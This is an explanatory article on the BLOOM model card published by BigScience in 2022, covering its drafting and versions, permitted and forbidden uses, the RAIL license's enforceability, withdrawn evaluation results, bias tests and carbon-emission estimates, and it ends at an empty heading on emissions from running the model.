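# The BLOOM Model Card (BigScience, 2022): What It Says About Use, Risk and Environmental Cost

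## What is the BLOOM model card, and how was it written?

BLOOM is a large language model, a program that continues a text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. BigScience, an open research project of over 1,000 volunteers, trained it on a French public supercomputer and released it in July 2022. The BLOOM model card is the document BigScience published with it on Hugging Face, a website where developers share machine-learning models. There, BigScience (2022) described how the model works, what went into it, who might use it and for what, which uses BigScience had not designed it for or regarded as abuse, its risks, and its test results.

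The project grew out of a grant of computing time on Jean Zay, a supercomputer south of Paris, from GENCI, the French agency for high-performance computing. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues recount in *BLOOM* (2022), the project's main paper, that Hugging Face, the company behind the website, and French language-technology researchers built a collaboration around the grant that soon became international. Over 1,200 people eventually registered, 30 working groups divided the work, and hundreds of people contributed directly to something the project released. Le Scao and colleagues count 38 countries among the participants. Hugging Face's release announcement, *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022), gives more than 70, and neither text explains its count.

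The final training run lasted 117 days, from 11 March to 6 July 2022, and used computing time worth an estimated €3 million. It produced a model with 176 billion parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts, that can write in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. Until shortly before then, most developers of large language models had kept their weights private. CNRS, the French national research center, contrasts BLOOM with big models that are "generally black boxes" in its statement *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever*. Anyone who accepts BLOOM's license can download the weights and run them on their own machines. BigScience would mostly not see how they used the model, so it had to include whatever it wanted them to know with the download.

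### What a model card is for

The model card format comes from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which proposed that developers publish a one- to two-page record with every trained model they release. The nine authors, eight of whom worked at Google, complained that people learned of a system's errors only after it was in use. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition failed to detect her face. She and other researchers went on to show that such systems make disproportionate errors on groups such as darker-skinned women. The documentation for these products, if there was any, gave buyers very little information.

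Above all, Mitchell and colleagues wanted test results broken down by group, because a model with a good average score can still fail badly on a minority of the people it is used on. They also asked for results on combinations of groups, and explained why with a lawsuit from 1976. Emma DeGraffenreid, a Black woman, and others sued General Motors over its hiring. The judges reasoned that the company hired plenty of women, as secretaries, and plenty of Black people, in its factories. But the women were white and the Black workers were men, so checking each group separately could not show that Black women were left out. In the same way, separate error rates for women and for Black people can hide a high error rate for Black women.

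The template by Mitchell and colleagues has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. They left developers free to adapt it, which BigScience needed to do because BLOOM writes open-ended text in dozens of languages. The paper's two worked examples, a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments, each perform a single task, so a tester can count errors group by group. Mitchell and colleagues tie the choice of groups to the model's intended use, but when that use is "language generation" in general, a tester has little guidance about which groups to compare.

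### Charter, license and card

BigScience designed the card to accompany an ethical charter and a license. *Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of how the three documents were meant to fit together. The charter states the project's values and how people *ought* to use the technology. The license sets out in legal terms how they *shall* use it. The card is technical documentation of how they *can* use it, covering what the model is, what it can do and where it fails.

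The charter treats inclusivity, diversity, reproducibility, openness and responsibility as ends in themselves, and accessibility, transparency, interdisciplinarity and multilingualism as means to them. Multilingualism, for instance, serves diversity, and the project could in principle replace it with another means to that end. Such a charter binds nobody outside the project, and Pistilli and colleagues state that it has practical force only through documents such as a license.

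Pistilli and colleagues trace reproducibility through the charter, the license and the model card. The charter commits BigScience to it, the license gives the public the right to reuse and study the model, and the card lists the 384 high-end graphics processors and the software needed to repeat the training. On accessibility, the charter calls for explanations that the wider public can follow, and Pistilli and colleagues describe the card as a tool "even for a non-specialist audience". The finished card is only partly accessible to such readers. Its glossary explains terms such as "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts text, but a lay reader will not understand the lines on "ALiBI positional encodings".

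The card was also supposed to influence the license, since drafters who know what a model can do and how it fails can better judge which harms to forbid. The four people who wrote *Stronger Together* all worked at Hugging Face and had helped to write the card. They were describing their own work a year later, so hindsight may have shaped their account, but two older documents mostly remove that doubt. The license, dated 19 May 2022, cites the charter and the model cards as sources in its preamble and says that some of its restrictions are based on the cards. Jernite, Talat and colleagues (2022) give the same account in *Social Context of LLMs*, published on 28 June, two weeks before BLOOM's release. They add other influences on the restrictions, including the participants' opinions and the draft European AI Act.

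The first dated version of the card is from 25 May, six days after the license, so if the card shaped the license, it did so as a draft. This is possible, because the drafters had opened a public repository for the card on 5 May, but it is impossible to tell from the surviving texts which clause came from where. The finished card refers readers to the license for the detailed restrictions.

The card is also partly prescriptive. One subsection opens by explaining that it covers "what users ought not do with the model", and in Pistilli and colleagues' scheme, "ought" belongs to the charter.

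Jernite and colleagues gave the card a broader purpose than the license had. It was to gather whatever might help people understand the model's behavior, especially people who had not helped build it. They also intended the writing process itself to be useful. The drafters had to think through bad uses and choose measures that would expose uneven errors between groups, which helped them decide which tests to run and which uses to prohibit. They called the card a "living document", which the project would update whenever someone tested the model on new tasks or new information turned up.

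### Who wrote it, and what is in it

Participants from several working groups wrote the card, along with similar cards for the model's checkpoints, the copies saved at intervals during training. According to Le Scao and colleagues, they wrote it mostly "live", discussing each section and splitting it into subsections based on the distinctions that came up. This method probably explains why some parts are so finely divided. For example, the card divides the people concerned with BLOOM into direct users, indirect users (those who use something built on the model) and others affected, a heading that also includes the French term *parties prenantes*, or stakeholders. This last group includes people whose writing went into the training data.

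The card lists 28 authors, ordered roughly by when they joined and how much time they spent. Margaret Mitchell, the first author of the 2018 proposal, is listed first, followed by Giada Pistilli and Yacine Jernite. Mitchell had moved to Hugging Face since the proposal. Because the person most closely associated with the format led its application to BLOOM, the card's departures from the template are not due to unfamiliarity with it.

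The model card has nine main sections, most of which are collapsed until the reader clicks on them. Many begin with a line about who the section is for.

The first section, *Model Details*, lists the developer, license, funders and contact address, then describes the architecture and hardware. *Training* covers the data, 1.6 terabytes of text, and has tables that break down two language families and the programming languages. The shares in these tables run from 0.7 percent for Hindi down to 0.00002 percent for Chi Tumbuka, a Bantu language, so the count of 46 languages includes some with very little training data. The section also gives the training dates, an estimate of the cost and a passage on environmental impact that still lacks carbon figures.

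*Uses* is the third section and the one closest to the license. It gives the model's purpose as enabling public research on language models, then lists intended uses, out-of-scope uses, misuse and the groups of people just described. *Risks and Limitations* is a short list of things the model may do, such as repeat stereotypes or present errors as fact. The three parts of *Evaluation* cover the metrics, the factors likely to make performance vary, and the results, most of which BigScience withdrew. The factors include language, subject area and "demographic characteristics, such as gender or nationality", but the section has no scores for any demographic group.

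Four *Recommendations* follow. One is that people who build on BLOOM should give those affected a way to respond, such as an email address. Another is that anyone who trains a further model from it should publish an updated card. Several definitions in the *Glossary* come from law. "High-stakes settings", for instance, are those like the high-risk and unacceptable-risk systems in the proposed European AI Act, which was still under negotiation in 2022. *More Information* links to engineering logs, blog posts and saved checkpoints, and the page ends with the list of *Model Card Authors*.

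The BLOOM model card is much longer than the 2018 template by Mitchell and colleagues. BigScience added a glossary and material on hardware, environmental impact, misuse and affected people. It dropped the section on evaluation data and gave little space to the quantitative analyses, which were central to the template.

### Versions and dates

BigScience wrote most of the card before the model was finished. Ecosyste.ms (2024), an index of open-source software, holds a copy of version 1.0. Several of the later dates come from the edit log that BigScience (2022) kept on Hugging Face.

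| Date in 2022 | Label on the card | State of the text |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May | 1.0 | Training in progress; 45 natural and 12 programming languages; cost of $7–15 million |
| 17 June | 1.2 | Cost now $2–5 million, as the equivalent in cloud computing |
| 3 July | 1.3 | New order of sections; more guidance on who should read what |
| 6 July | 1.3 | New line on users who take the model to be sentient |

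The largest edit, on 3 July, added 195 lines and removed 187. It was titled *Updates the model card in light of more developed format* and made by the user meg, who is almost certainly Mitchell, judging by Mitchell's email address at Hugging Face. meg explained that Hugging Face had been working out specifications for model cards from "our exhaustive survey of model cards". BLOOM's card was therefore also an early trial of the company's own format. The new version opened by explaining what a language model is, and grouped the data, computing details and environmental passage under *Training*. meg left the old table of contents in place, so for a time it did not match the order of the page.

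Some of the smaller changes matter more to a user. Up to 3 July, the card stated that the model's output "appears factual but is not correct", which, read literally, means that BLOOM is always wrong. The current wording is "may not be correct". The language counts rose to 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages, and Niklas Muennighoff became the card's 28th author.

The card kept the label "Version 1.3 / 6 July 2022" through later edits. It includes a notice that BigScience withdrew test scores for the final model. Training ended on 6 July, so BigScience can hardly have tested the model, published the scores, found them wrong and withdrawn them that same day. Readers who cite the card therefore cannot rely on its version number to identify the text.

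Further down, the same page lists "Version: 1.0.0". 1.3 is probably the card's version number and 1.0.0 the model's, since 1.0.0 appears among the basic facts about BLOOM and has not changed since May 2022. The page has no note explaining the difference.

The card's release date is also a day out. Its "Release Date Estimate", carried over from version 1.0, is Monday, 11 July 2022, but Hugging Face dated its announcement 12 July and wrote that the release was happening "today". The French computing agency GENCI's notice, *Delivery of the largest "open science" multilingual language model ever produced* (2022), has the same date. In August 2026 the card still included the estimate, along with a promise that a breakdown of the project's participants was "forthcoming".

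## Which uses does the card allow, advise against and forbid, and which of those words bind users?

The *Uses* section of the card opens with BLOOM's research purpose, then lists intended uses under two headings. Direct use covers generating text and studying the output, for example with cloze tests, where the model fills in a missing word. Downstream use covers adapting the model to extract information from documents, answer questions and summarize. Neither list is meant to be complete.

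Out-of-scope uses are those that BigScience did not design the model for, whatever the user's intentions. They include any use in biomedicine, politics, law or finance, and scoring people for jobs, education or credit. BigScience also excluded making critical automatic decisions, generating factual content, writing "reliable summaries" and making predictions that have to be correct. Misuse means using the model with the intention to do harm. The examples are spam, disinformation, defamation, harassment, deception, impersonation or surveillance without consent, and text that does not credit the model. Uncredited text fits badly under misuse, since a user can leave out the credit by oversight.

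The card's list of direct users includes students, educators, the general public, developers, researchers, civil rights groups and "non-commercial entities". It does not include companies, although the license lets them use BLOOM. Besides indirect users, the card lists others affected by the model, including people mentioned in its output and people exposed to "decisions based on" it. BigScience evidently expected some users to base decisions about people on BLOOM, even though it put the more serious decisions out of scope.

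### Definitions borrowed from law

BigScience defined several key terms by reference to legislation and other outside documents. For "high-stakes settings", it used the draft European AI Act, which, as Pistilli and colleagues explain, treated automated job selection as high-risk and banned social scoring. It defined "critical decisions" as those similar to the ones in the proposed US Algorithmic Accountability Act. The glossary refers to the Universal Declaration for human rights and to European, South African and Chinese law for personal data. BigScience wrote its own definition of "deception", with examples that include "deadbots" (chatbots that imitate a dead person) and documents whose readers do not know that a machine wrote them.

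By borrowing its definition of "high-stakes", BigScience avoided writing its own list of dangerous settings, but it also made the card depend on texts that could change. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, but the card still refers to the proposal, so readers cannot tell whether "high-stakes" now follows the final law or the draft.

The card also seems to contradict itself. It lists summarization and question answering as intended uses but puts "reliable summaries" and "factual content" out of scope, even though most questions call for facts. BigScience probably meant that people may build and study such tools but should not depend on the answers without checking them. That reading fits the research purpose and the warning that output may be incorrect. However, the card has no guidance on how much checking is enough or whether a developer who fine-tunes BLOOM to summarize well may then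 rely on the summaries. The excluded subject areas raise a similar problem, because a researcher who measures BLOOM's errors on medical text is doing the public research BigScience intended in a field it excluded.

### Card and license compared

The card refers readers to the license for details, but the two documents' lists differ a good deal. Attachment A of the RAIL License v1.0 (BigScience, 2022) lists 13 forbidden uses, which some copies number and others letter.

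| Use | Card | Attachment A |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Out of scope, like all biomedical uses | Forbidden (item 12) |
| Law enforcement, courts, immigration, asylum | Out of scope, like all legal uses | Forbidden (13) |
| Impersonation | Misuse if without consent | Forbidden, with no exception for consent (7) |
| Undisclosed machine text | Misuse | Forbidden (5) |
| Defamation and harassment | Misuse | Forbidden (6) |
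| Disinformation | Misuse | Forbidden if verifiably false and meant to harm (3) |
| Automated decisions | Out of scope if critical | Forbidden if fully automated and if they harm legal rights or create or change a binding obligation (8) |
| Finance | Out of scope | Not named |
| Scoring people for jobs, education or credit | Out of scope | Not named |
| Spam | Misuse | Not named |
| Surveillance without consent | Misuse | Not named |
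| Factual content, reliable summaries | Out of scope | Not named |
| Spreading personal information that can harm someone | Listed as a risk, not a use | Forbidden (4) |
| Exploiting minors or vulnerable groups | Not named | Forbidden (2, 10) |
| Discrimination | Not named | Forbidden, even if unintended (9, 11) |

Item 1 forbids any use that breaks an applicable law, so it covers some uses that the other items leave out, such as sending spam in a country that bans it.

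Even where the lists overlap, the wording can mislead users. The card counts text "without attribution to the model" as misuse and cites the license for this, but the license has no such rule. Item 5 of the license requires users to make clear that a machine wrote the text, which they can do without mentioning BLOOM. Item 5 is also carelessly worded. It forbids spreading text without "disclaiming that the text is machine generated", but BigScience clearly meant "disclosing", since to disclaim something usually means to deny it.

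In a short description for the OECD's catalogue page on the *BigScience BLOOM Responsible AI License (RAIL) 1.0*, BigScience said it restricted uses because of the model's technical limitations and because of ethical and legal concerns. Medical advice was probably restricted for the first reason and impersonation for the second. A model that presents errors as fact is no better suited to judging borrowers than to interpreting blood tests, so these reasons don't explain why Attachment A omits credit scoring.

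### A bank that scores loan applicants

If a bank used BLOOM to read loan applications and score the applicants, the use would be out of scope under the card for three reasons: it is in finance, it scores people for credit, and it affects their livelihood. But the card's scope limits are only advice, so the bank would break no agreement by ignoring them.

Whether the license forbids this depends largely on what the bank does with the score. Item 8 forbids fully automated decisions that create binding obligations, so it covers a system that approves loans by itself. The case for applying it is weaker if the system only rejects people, because applicants usually have no legal right to a loan. If a loan officer makes the real decision, item 8 probably does not apply.

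The bank also has to consider item 11, which covers any use that has the effect of discriminating on legally protected characteristics. If BLOOM gave women lower scores than men with the same finances, the bank could be in breach even if nobody intended it. Item 9 extends to discrimination based on "known or predicted personal or personality characteristics". The license does not define "discriminating". If it means treating people differently, item 9 bans all credit scoring, because every credit score sorts people by a prediction about them, but if it means treating people unfairly, item 9 bans only some credit scoring.

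A bank with a human decision-maker and evenhanded scores could thus plausibly comply with the license while using BLOOM for something it was not designed for. The bank could not use the card to check whether its scores were evenhanded, because the card has no results for demographic groups. Still, the card's warnings might have some indirect legal effect. Paragraph 9 of the license makes users "solely responsible" for deciding whether their use is appropriate, and a rejected applicant who sued the bank under some other law could cite the card to show that the bank had been warned.

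### How the license binds users

The BLOOM license cites *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), which proposed using licenses, alongside legislation, to make responsible use "legally enforceable". Its first author, Danish Contractor, later helped write the BLOOM card. Contractor also worked with the RAIL Initiative, a group founded in 2019 to promote such licenses. The RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* defines a RAIL license as one that restricts what people may do with the licensed material and requires anyone who passes the material on to impose at least the same restrictions.

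In BLOOM's case, paragraphs 4 to 7 do most of this work:

- Paragraph 4 lets users share or host the model, changed or unchanged. They must write the restrictions into any agreement with their own users as an "enforceable provision", give notice of them, and hand on a copy of the license. They must also mark any files they changed.
- Paragraph 5 forbids the uses in Attachment A. It also obliges users to require their own users to comply.
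- Under paragraph 6, BigScience claims no rights in the text that BLOOM produces. Users are accountable for the text, and they may not use it in ways that the license forbids.
- In paragraph 7, BigScience reserves the right to restrict forbidden uses, "remotely or otherwise", and to update the model. Users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version.

A developer can remotely restrict a model that runs on its own servers, but BigScience has no evident way to restrict weights on someone else's machine.

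The restrictions also apply to BLOOM's derivatives, which the license defines broadly. They include modified copies and any model trained on BLOOM's output to perform similarly, a technique called distillation. If a company had BLOOM write a million answers and trained a small model to imitate them, Attachment A would apply to the small model even though it contained none of BLOOM's weights. The source code is exempt because BigScience had already released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open source license with no restrictions on use.

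The card's four recommendations are not binding. BigScience asked users to tell indirect users when the model created the content they are working with, to know the model's risks and add an age warning or a blocking interface where necessary, to provide an updated card for derived models, and to give those affected a way to respond. Only the first has a counterpart in the license, in item 5. Someone who builds on BLOOM must pass on the license but may leave out the card, so the next user might receive the prohibitions without the warnings about errors and stereotypes. Pistilli and colleagues point out that a later license, for the BigCode project, does require an updated card.

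### Why BigScience allowed commercial use

Jernite and colleagues recount that BigScience first discussed a non-commercial license. It dropped the idea because it could not settle what counted as commercial, and because whether a use was commercial often mattered less to the risk of harm than other aspects of the use. The examples in Attachment A support the second reason. A volunteer who floods a forum with defamatory posts does harm without earning anything, and a company may sell a translation tool without harming anybody.

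Some users still misunderstood the terms. In the Hugging Face discussion *bigscience BLOOM is a non-commercial model??*, Louis-P asked whether small organizations could use the model. A BigScience member replied that the license did not rule out commercial use in general, but that its restrictions might prohibit particular applications and had to be passed on with any product.

### Objections to the restrictions

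In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, yjernite invited comments on Hugging Face, and a user called murawaki raised a "serious concern" about item 5, which requires a label saying that a machine wrote the text. murawaki researches linguistic steganography, which hides a secret message in ordinary-looking text so that a censor does not notice it. The label would defeat that purpose. murawaki conceded that existing systems were only demonstrations, but argued that they could become useful against censorship and that the clause threatened the whole field if other licenses adopted it.

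A BigScience member thanked murawaki and promised to discuss the point with others. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, a page of answers about a nearly identical successor license, gives a fuller reply. It says that people with a harmless use that falls under a restriction can ask the licensor for an exception. That leaves research dependent on the licensor's permission. The complaint seems justified, because item 5 applies "in any context" and, unlike item 3 on false information, does not require intent to harm.

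A broader objection is that software with forbidden uses is not open source. The standard definition, maintained by the Open Source Initiative, does not allow licenses to discriminate against fields of endeavor, so any license with a list like Attachment A fails to meet it. The organization's *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?* summarizes a webinar at which some argued for a separate term such as "responsible source". BigScience can accept most of this. It described the license as "open and permissive", not as open source, and argued that an open license does not by itself make anyone's use responsible. The remaining disagreement is over whether a developer should limit what others do with a model.

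According to Slashdot, the Free Software Foundation argued in April 2026 that such limits fail to address what matters, because RAIL licenses do not require developers to release the training data, settings and source code that people need to control their own computing. BLOOM's license does not require this either, but the criticism is weaker against BLOOM itself because BigScience published its code, training logs and saved checkpoints anyway.

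Vagueness is a more practical problem, as the bank's trouble with "discriminating" shows. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) argue that RAIL licenses need standard clauses to avoid confusing users, with room for tailored ones in fields such as medicine. This criticism comes partly from people who worked on BLOOM, since Contractor and Jernite are co-authors. Standard wording would let users learn one set of terms, but it would not settle how a court would interpret them.

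### Who could enforce the license?

In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell examined clauses in the successor license that match paragraphs 4 and 5 of BLOOM's. Mitchell imagines a company that improves a BigScience model and a user who harasses people online with the company's version. Mitchell's answer is "I don't know" on whether the victim or BigScience could sue the harasser for breaking the license, whether the company would have to act, and whether BigScience could sue the company if it did not. The restrictions must be "enforceable", but the license does not specify who can enforce them, and "require" could mean anything from a line in the terms of service to a lawsuit. Mitchell would have given victims an explicit right to sue and obliged companies to report suspected violations.

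BLOOM's own license raises further doubts. The licensor is "the participants of BigScience", more than a thousand volunteers whose project wound down in 2022. The license names no court or governing law. This matters because, as Pistilli and colleagues note, countries differ on whether breaking a license is a breach of contract or copyright infringement. The license also grants an "irrevocable" copyright license and has no clause ending a user's rights if they break Attachment A.

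BigScience may have no copyright in BLOOM's weights to license. Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that model weights are probably not copyrightable in the United States, because an automated process produces them and they are purely functional. A developer could still rely on contract law, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it. This limit particularly weakens BLOOM's rule on distillation, because a stranger who trains a model on BLOOM output that someone else posted online has not agreed to the license.

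Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, are more hopeful about licenses. They doubt that a use policy binds anyone unless the developer writes it into binding terms, as BLOOM's license does. This suggests BigScience was right to move at least some of its prohibitions out of the card. But they also warn that US courts are skeptical of terms that users never clearly saw, and that developers often cannot monitor what happens to open-weight models, which anyone can download. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, call the tools for detecting violations "severely lacking". Software can scan code for a licensed model, but it may not reveal what people use the model for.

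The RAIL Initiative replies that enforcement is up to the licensor, and that restrictions deter people even when nobody enforces them, because they could still be enforced. Kyle Mitchell agrees that a credible threat of enforcement can work well, at least against people with something to lose. A bank with a legal department might well avoid BLOOM because of item 8, but an anonymous harasser has much less reason to worry. Chae and colleagues would therefore add measures that don't need a court, such as having hosting platforms remove models repeatedly linked to misuse.

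So far the threat has been mostly theoretical. In late 2024 Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce responsible-use terms. They considered the image generator Stable Diffusion a perfect test case. Its first license was adapted from BLOOM's, and people were openly using such models to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The San Francisco City Attorney sued website operators over such images, but the city was not a party to any model license and sued under California's law against unfair business practices. In May 2025 McDuff and colleagues wrote that courts had not yet tested the clauses, and in 2026 Chae and colleagues argued the question from older cases about software and websites.

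## How fully did the card report BLOOM's risks, test results and environmental cost?

Under *Risks and Limitations*, BigScience warned that BLOOM may:

- overrepresent some viewpoints and underrepresent others
- contain stereotypes
- contain personal information
- generate hateful, violent, discriminatory or sexual text
- make errors, including presenting false information as fact
- generate irrelevant or repetitive text
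- lead users to attribute human traits to it, such as consciousness

The card's list of risks has no rates or severities. A reader cannot tell whether hateful text appears in one output in ten or one in a million, or whether it is more common in Arabic than in English. BigScience could not have measured this while the model was still in training, but it added no figures afterwards. Users would therefore have to run their own tests to find out whether they need the age warning or blocking interface that the card recommends.

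The item about human traits was added late, on 6 July 2022, and originally read "Users may perceive the language capabilities of the model as indicative of consciousness." In *Adding blurb about mistaking sentience*, meg described this as "Trying not to assert it's NOT sentient/conscious" while noting that people may see the model as sentient or conscious. The word "mistaking" in the edit's title is less neutral than the item's text. The same edit also made the card more cautious by changing "is not correct" to "may not be correct".

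### The withdrawn test results

In August 2022 the card still had a long table comparing BLOOM with OPT-175B, a Meta model of almost the same size. Muennighoff's edit *Correct HumanEval scores* shows part of the table, including results for WSC, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. BLOOM scored 0.519 and OPT scored 0.413. A later edit, listed in BigScience's *Commit History* as "Remove incorrect evaluation results", removed nearly all the results.

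BigScience replaced the scores with a warning that they "were not correct" and that it had released them "without the approval of the evaluation working group". It did not explain which scores were wrong or why. In August 2026 the warning still included the words "currently in the process of fixing the evaluations". Admitting the mistake was better than quietly deleting the table, but anyone who had already quoted a score could not find out whether it was correct. The card links to the raw result files and to the main BLOOM paper, which has many other test results.

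The one benchmark left on the card is HumanEval, which tests whether short Python programs written by a model work when run. BLOOM solved 15.5 percent of the problems with one attempt each, 32.8 percent with ten and 57.2 percent with a hundred. The last two figures are slightly higher than the original ones because, as Muennighoff explained, the first scoring had not removed the marker that ends each piece of generated text. The 2024 journal version of the BLOOM paper still has the older figures.

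The comparison with OPT beside these scores makes BLOOM look better than it should, because OPT solved almost none of the problems, even with a hundred attempts. Le Scao and colleagues compare BLOOM with models that are better at programming. GPT-NeoX, which is about a ninth of BLOOM's size, solved 15.4 percent of the problems on the first attempt, and OpenAI's Codex, which specializes in code, solved 28.8 percent.

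The card also gives the model's final loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, as 1.939 on the training data and 2.061 on held-out data. It lists perplexity as 7.045. Perplexity is normally *e* raised to the power of the loss, which would be 6.95 for the training data and 7.85 for the held-out data. The card's figure matches neither, and BigScience did not state which text it used to calculate perplexity.

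None of these results covers the factors BigScience had listed, such as human language and demographic group. The card gives English and Yoruba as examples of languages, and Le Scao and colleagues found that BLOOM handled Yoruba badly, with very poor translations between Swahili and Yoruba. They also trained simple classifiers to detect grammatical features, such as tense, from BLOOM's internal representations of sentences. For Yoruba, these classifiers scored 0.36, below the 0.43 for random guessing. A Yoruba speaker deciding whether to use BLOOM would have learned more from either result than from the card's evaluation section.

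### Tests of bias and toxicity

BigScience tested BLOOM for social bias but published the results only in the paper. Le Scao and colleagues used CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs that differ only in the group they mention, such as "Women can't drive" and "Men can't drive". They asked BLOOM which sentence in each pair was more likely or realistic. A model with no overall preference for stereotypes would score 50.

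| Type of bias | Pairs | English | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 115 | 53.82 | 53.01 |
| Socioeconomic status | 196 | 51.05 | 52.22 |
| Gender | 321 | 51.17 | 51.24 |
| Ethnicity or color | 460 | 50.05 | 50.48 |
| Nationality | 253 | 49.25 | 48.49 |
| Disability | 66 | 48.49 | 49.16 |
| All types, including others | 1,677 | 49.78 | 50.61 |

Le Scao and colleagues concluded that this "suggests an overall absence of bias" on the test. They added that both overall scores' differences from 50 were statistically significant, though the differences are tiny. They cautioned that the test's original validation does not apply to a model like BLOOM, that the test covers only two of the model's languages, and that wider use could produce different results.

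The bias scores may also partly reflect BLOOM's difficulty with this kind of question, since a model that could not do the task would score about 50 too. Elsewhere in the paper, BLOOM performed close to chance on several multiple-choice tests when it was given no examples, and it improved only after further training to follow instructions.

Le Scao and colleagues also report results from HELM, an outside benchmark of many models in English. BLOOM was about average for bias and slightly more toxic than average. It was among the best for fairness, which in HELM means roughly that a model stays accurate when testers change details such as the dialect of a question or the gender of the people in it.

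*Comparing Biases and the Impact of Multilingual Training across Multiple Languages* (2023) describes how outside researchers tested BLOOM for bias by having it label sentences about different social groups as positive, neutral or negative in several languages. BLOOM was accurate in English, worse in Spanish and no better than chance in Chinese, even though its training data contained more Chinese than Spanish by file size. The instructions were all in English, which may have made the other languages harder. The researchers did not compare BLOOM's accuracy between social groups, so their results do not settle whether it treats those groups differently.

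*Understanding BLOOM* (2022) reports toxicity scores for a 1.7-billion-parameter version of the model, including 0.26 overall, 0.101 for insults and 0.029 for attacks on someone's identity. These scores do not transfer to the full model, which is a hundred times larger, but they show that testers could measure some of the risks the card warns about. None of these tests measured how often BLOOM reveals personal information. BigScience had considered that risk, since it reserved 200 places in the model's vocabulary for possible uses such as placeholders for private details.

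### Carbon figures that remained "forthcoming"

The card's passage on environmental impact first notes that the Jean Zay supercomputer uses mostly nuclear energy and that its waste heat warms campus housing. It then has entries for carbon emissions and electricity use. During training, BigScience marked the emissions as "Forthcoming upon completion of training". It later shortened this to "Forthcoming", and both entries still read that way in August 2026.

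Some readers objected, including Charlolegossbo, who wrote in *Why are the training carbon emissions still not available* that the heading "environmental impact" was misleading because such impact goes far beyond carbon dioxide and includes, for example, damage from uranium mining. A BigScience member replied that the team was still gathering data and would provide all the information it could. The complaint was partly fair, because the two facts BigScience had published were both favorable and neither was a measurement.

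A separate study, *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023), estimated the emissions from making the equipment, training the model and running it. Its first version came out on 3 November 2022, four months after training ended. In *Add carbon emissions metadata*, Chaumond then added one of the study's results to the card's header, a block of data at the top of the file that software reads but the page does not show as part of its text.

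The header lists carbon emissions of 24_700_000, which is 24.7 tonnes, since the unit is grams according to Hugging Face's *Displaying carbon emissions for your model*. In the discussion of *Add carbon emissions metadata*, a BigScience member wrote that the visible section "should be filled" too, but left that to a colleague with the username sasha, presumably Sasha Luccioni. As of August 2026, nobody had filled it in.

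In *Fixed CO2 metadata in README.md*, Croc-Prog-HF later proposed writing the value as 24700000, without the underscores, which some software does not accept in numbers. Croc-Prog-HF wanted the website to display the emissions correctly and did not dispute the estimate.

### How much carbon did the training emit?

Luccioni and colleagues began with the number of GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour. They multiplied this by the processor's maximum rated power, 0.4 kilowatts, and then by the emissions from each kilowatt-hour of French electricity:

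- 1,082,990 GPU-hours × 0.4 kW = 433,196 kWh
- 433,196 kWh × 57 g CO2eq per kWh = 24.7 tonnes CO2eq

CO2eq, or carbon dioxide equivalent, is a unit that puts the warming effects of different greenhouse gases on one scale. The 24.7 tonnes are BLOOM's *dynamic* emissions, which come from running the computation itself.

A reader could have come close to this figure while it was still "forthcoming", because BigScience had published most of the data needed. The card lists 384 processors and training dates of 11 March to 5 July, which is 116 days, or about 1.07 million GPU-hours. Multiplying that by the processor's rated power and the carbon intensity of French electricity, both of which were public, gives 24.4 tonnes.

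Luccioni and colleagues then added two sources of emissions that such estimates often leave out. *Idle* emissions come from keeping the cluster switched on. The team measured 27 kilowatts for cooling, networks and other infrastructure, plus 64 kilowatts for servers that were on but not working. Over the whole training run, this came to 256,646 kWh, or 14.6 tonnes of CO2eq. *Embodied* emissions come from making the equipment. The team assumed 2,500 kilograms of CO2eq for each server and 150 for each processor, spread these over six years of use, and assigned 11.2 tonnes to BLOOM. This estimate is rough because the server figure came from a similar server and Nvidia did not publish emissions for its processors.

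The total is 50.5 tonnes, but the main BLOOM paper gives 81:

| Emissions, in tonnes CO2eq | Luccioni and colleagues | Le Scao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | 24.7 | 25 |
| Idle | 14.6 | 45 |
| Embodied | 11.2 | 11 |
| Total | 50.5 | 81 |

The whole difference is in the idle emissions. Le Scao and colleagues gave the higher figure in the first version of their paper and kept it without explanation in the journal version of June 2024, a year after the carbon study appeared in the same journal, although Luccioni worked on both papers. The lower figure is more credible. At 57 grams per kilowatt-hour, 45 tonnes would mean the idle cluster drew about 280 kilowatts throughout the run, but Luccioni and colleagues measured only 200 kilowatts for the entire system while training BLOOM.

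Even 50.5 tonnes may be somewhat high for the sources it covers. By the same measurements, training used about 109 kilowatts of extra power, which would make the dynamic emissions about 17.5 tonnes and the total about 43 tonnes. The calculation from rated power probably counts some electricity twice, because a processor's rated power includes what it draws when idle. However, the study leaves out the manufacture of network and cooling equipment.

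Luccioni and colleagues estimate that all of BigScience's experiments together produced 66.3 tonnes of dynamic emissions, 37 percent of them from the final model. Including idle and embodied emissions, their estimate for the project is about 124 tonnes. The card counts preliminary experiments in its cost estimate of $2–5 million but not in the emissions reported in its header.

### Emissions from running BLOOM

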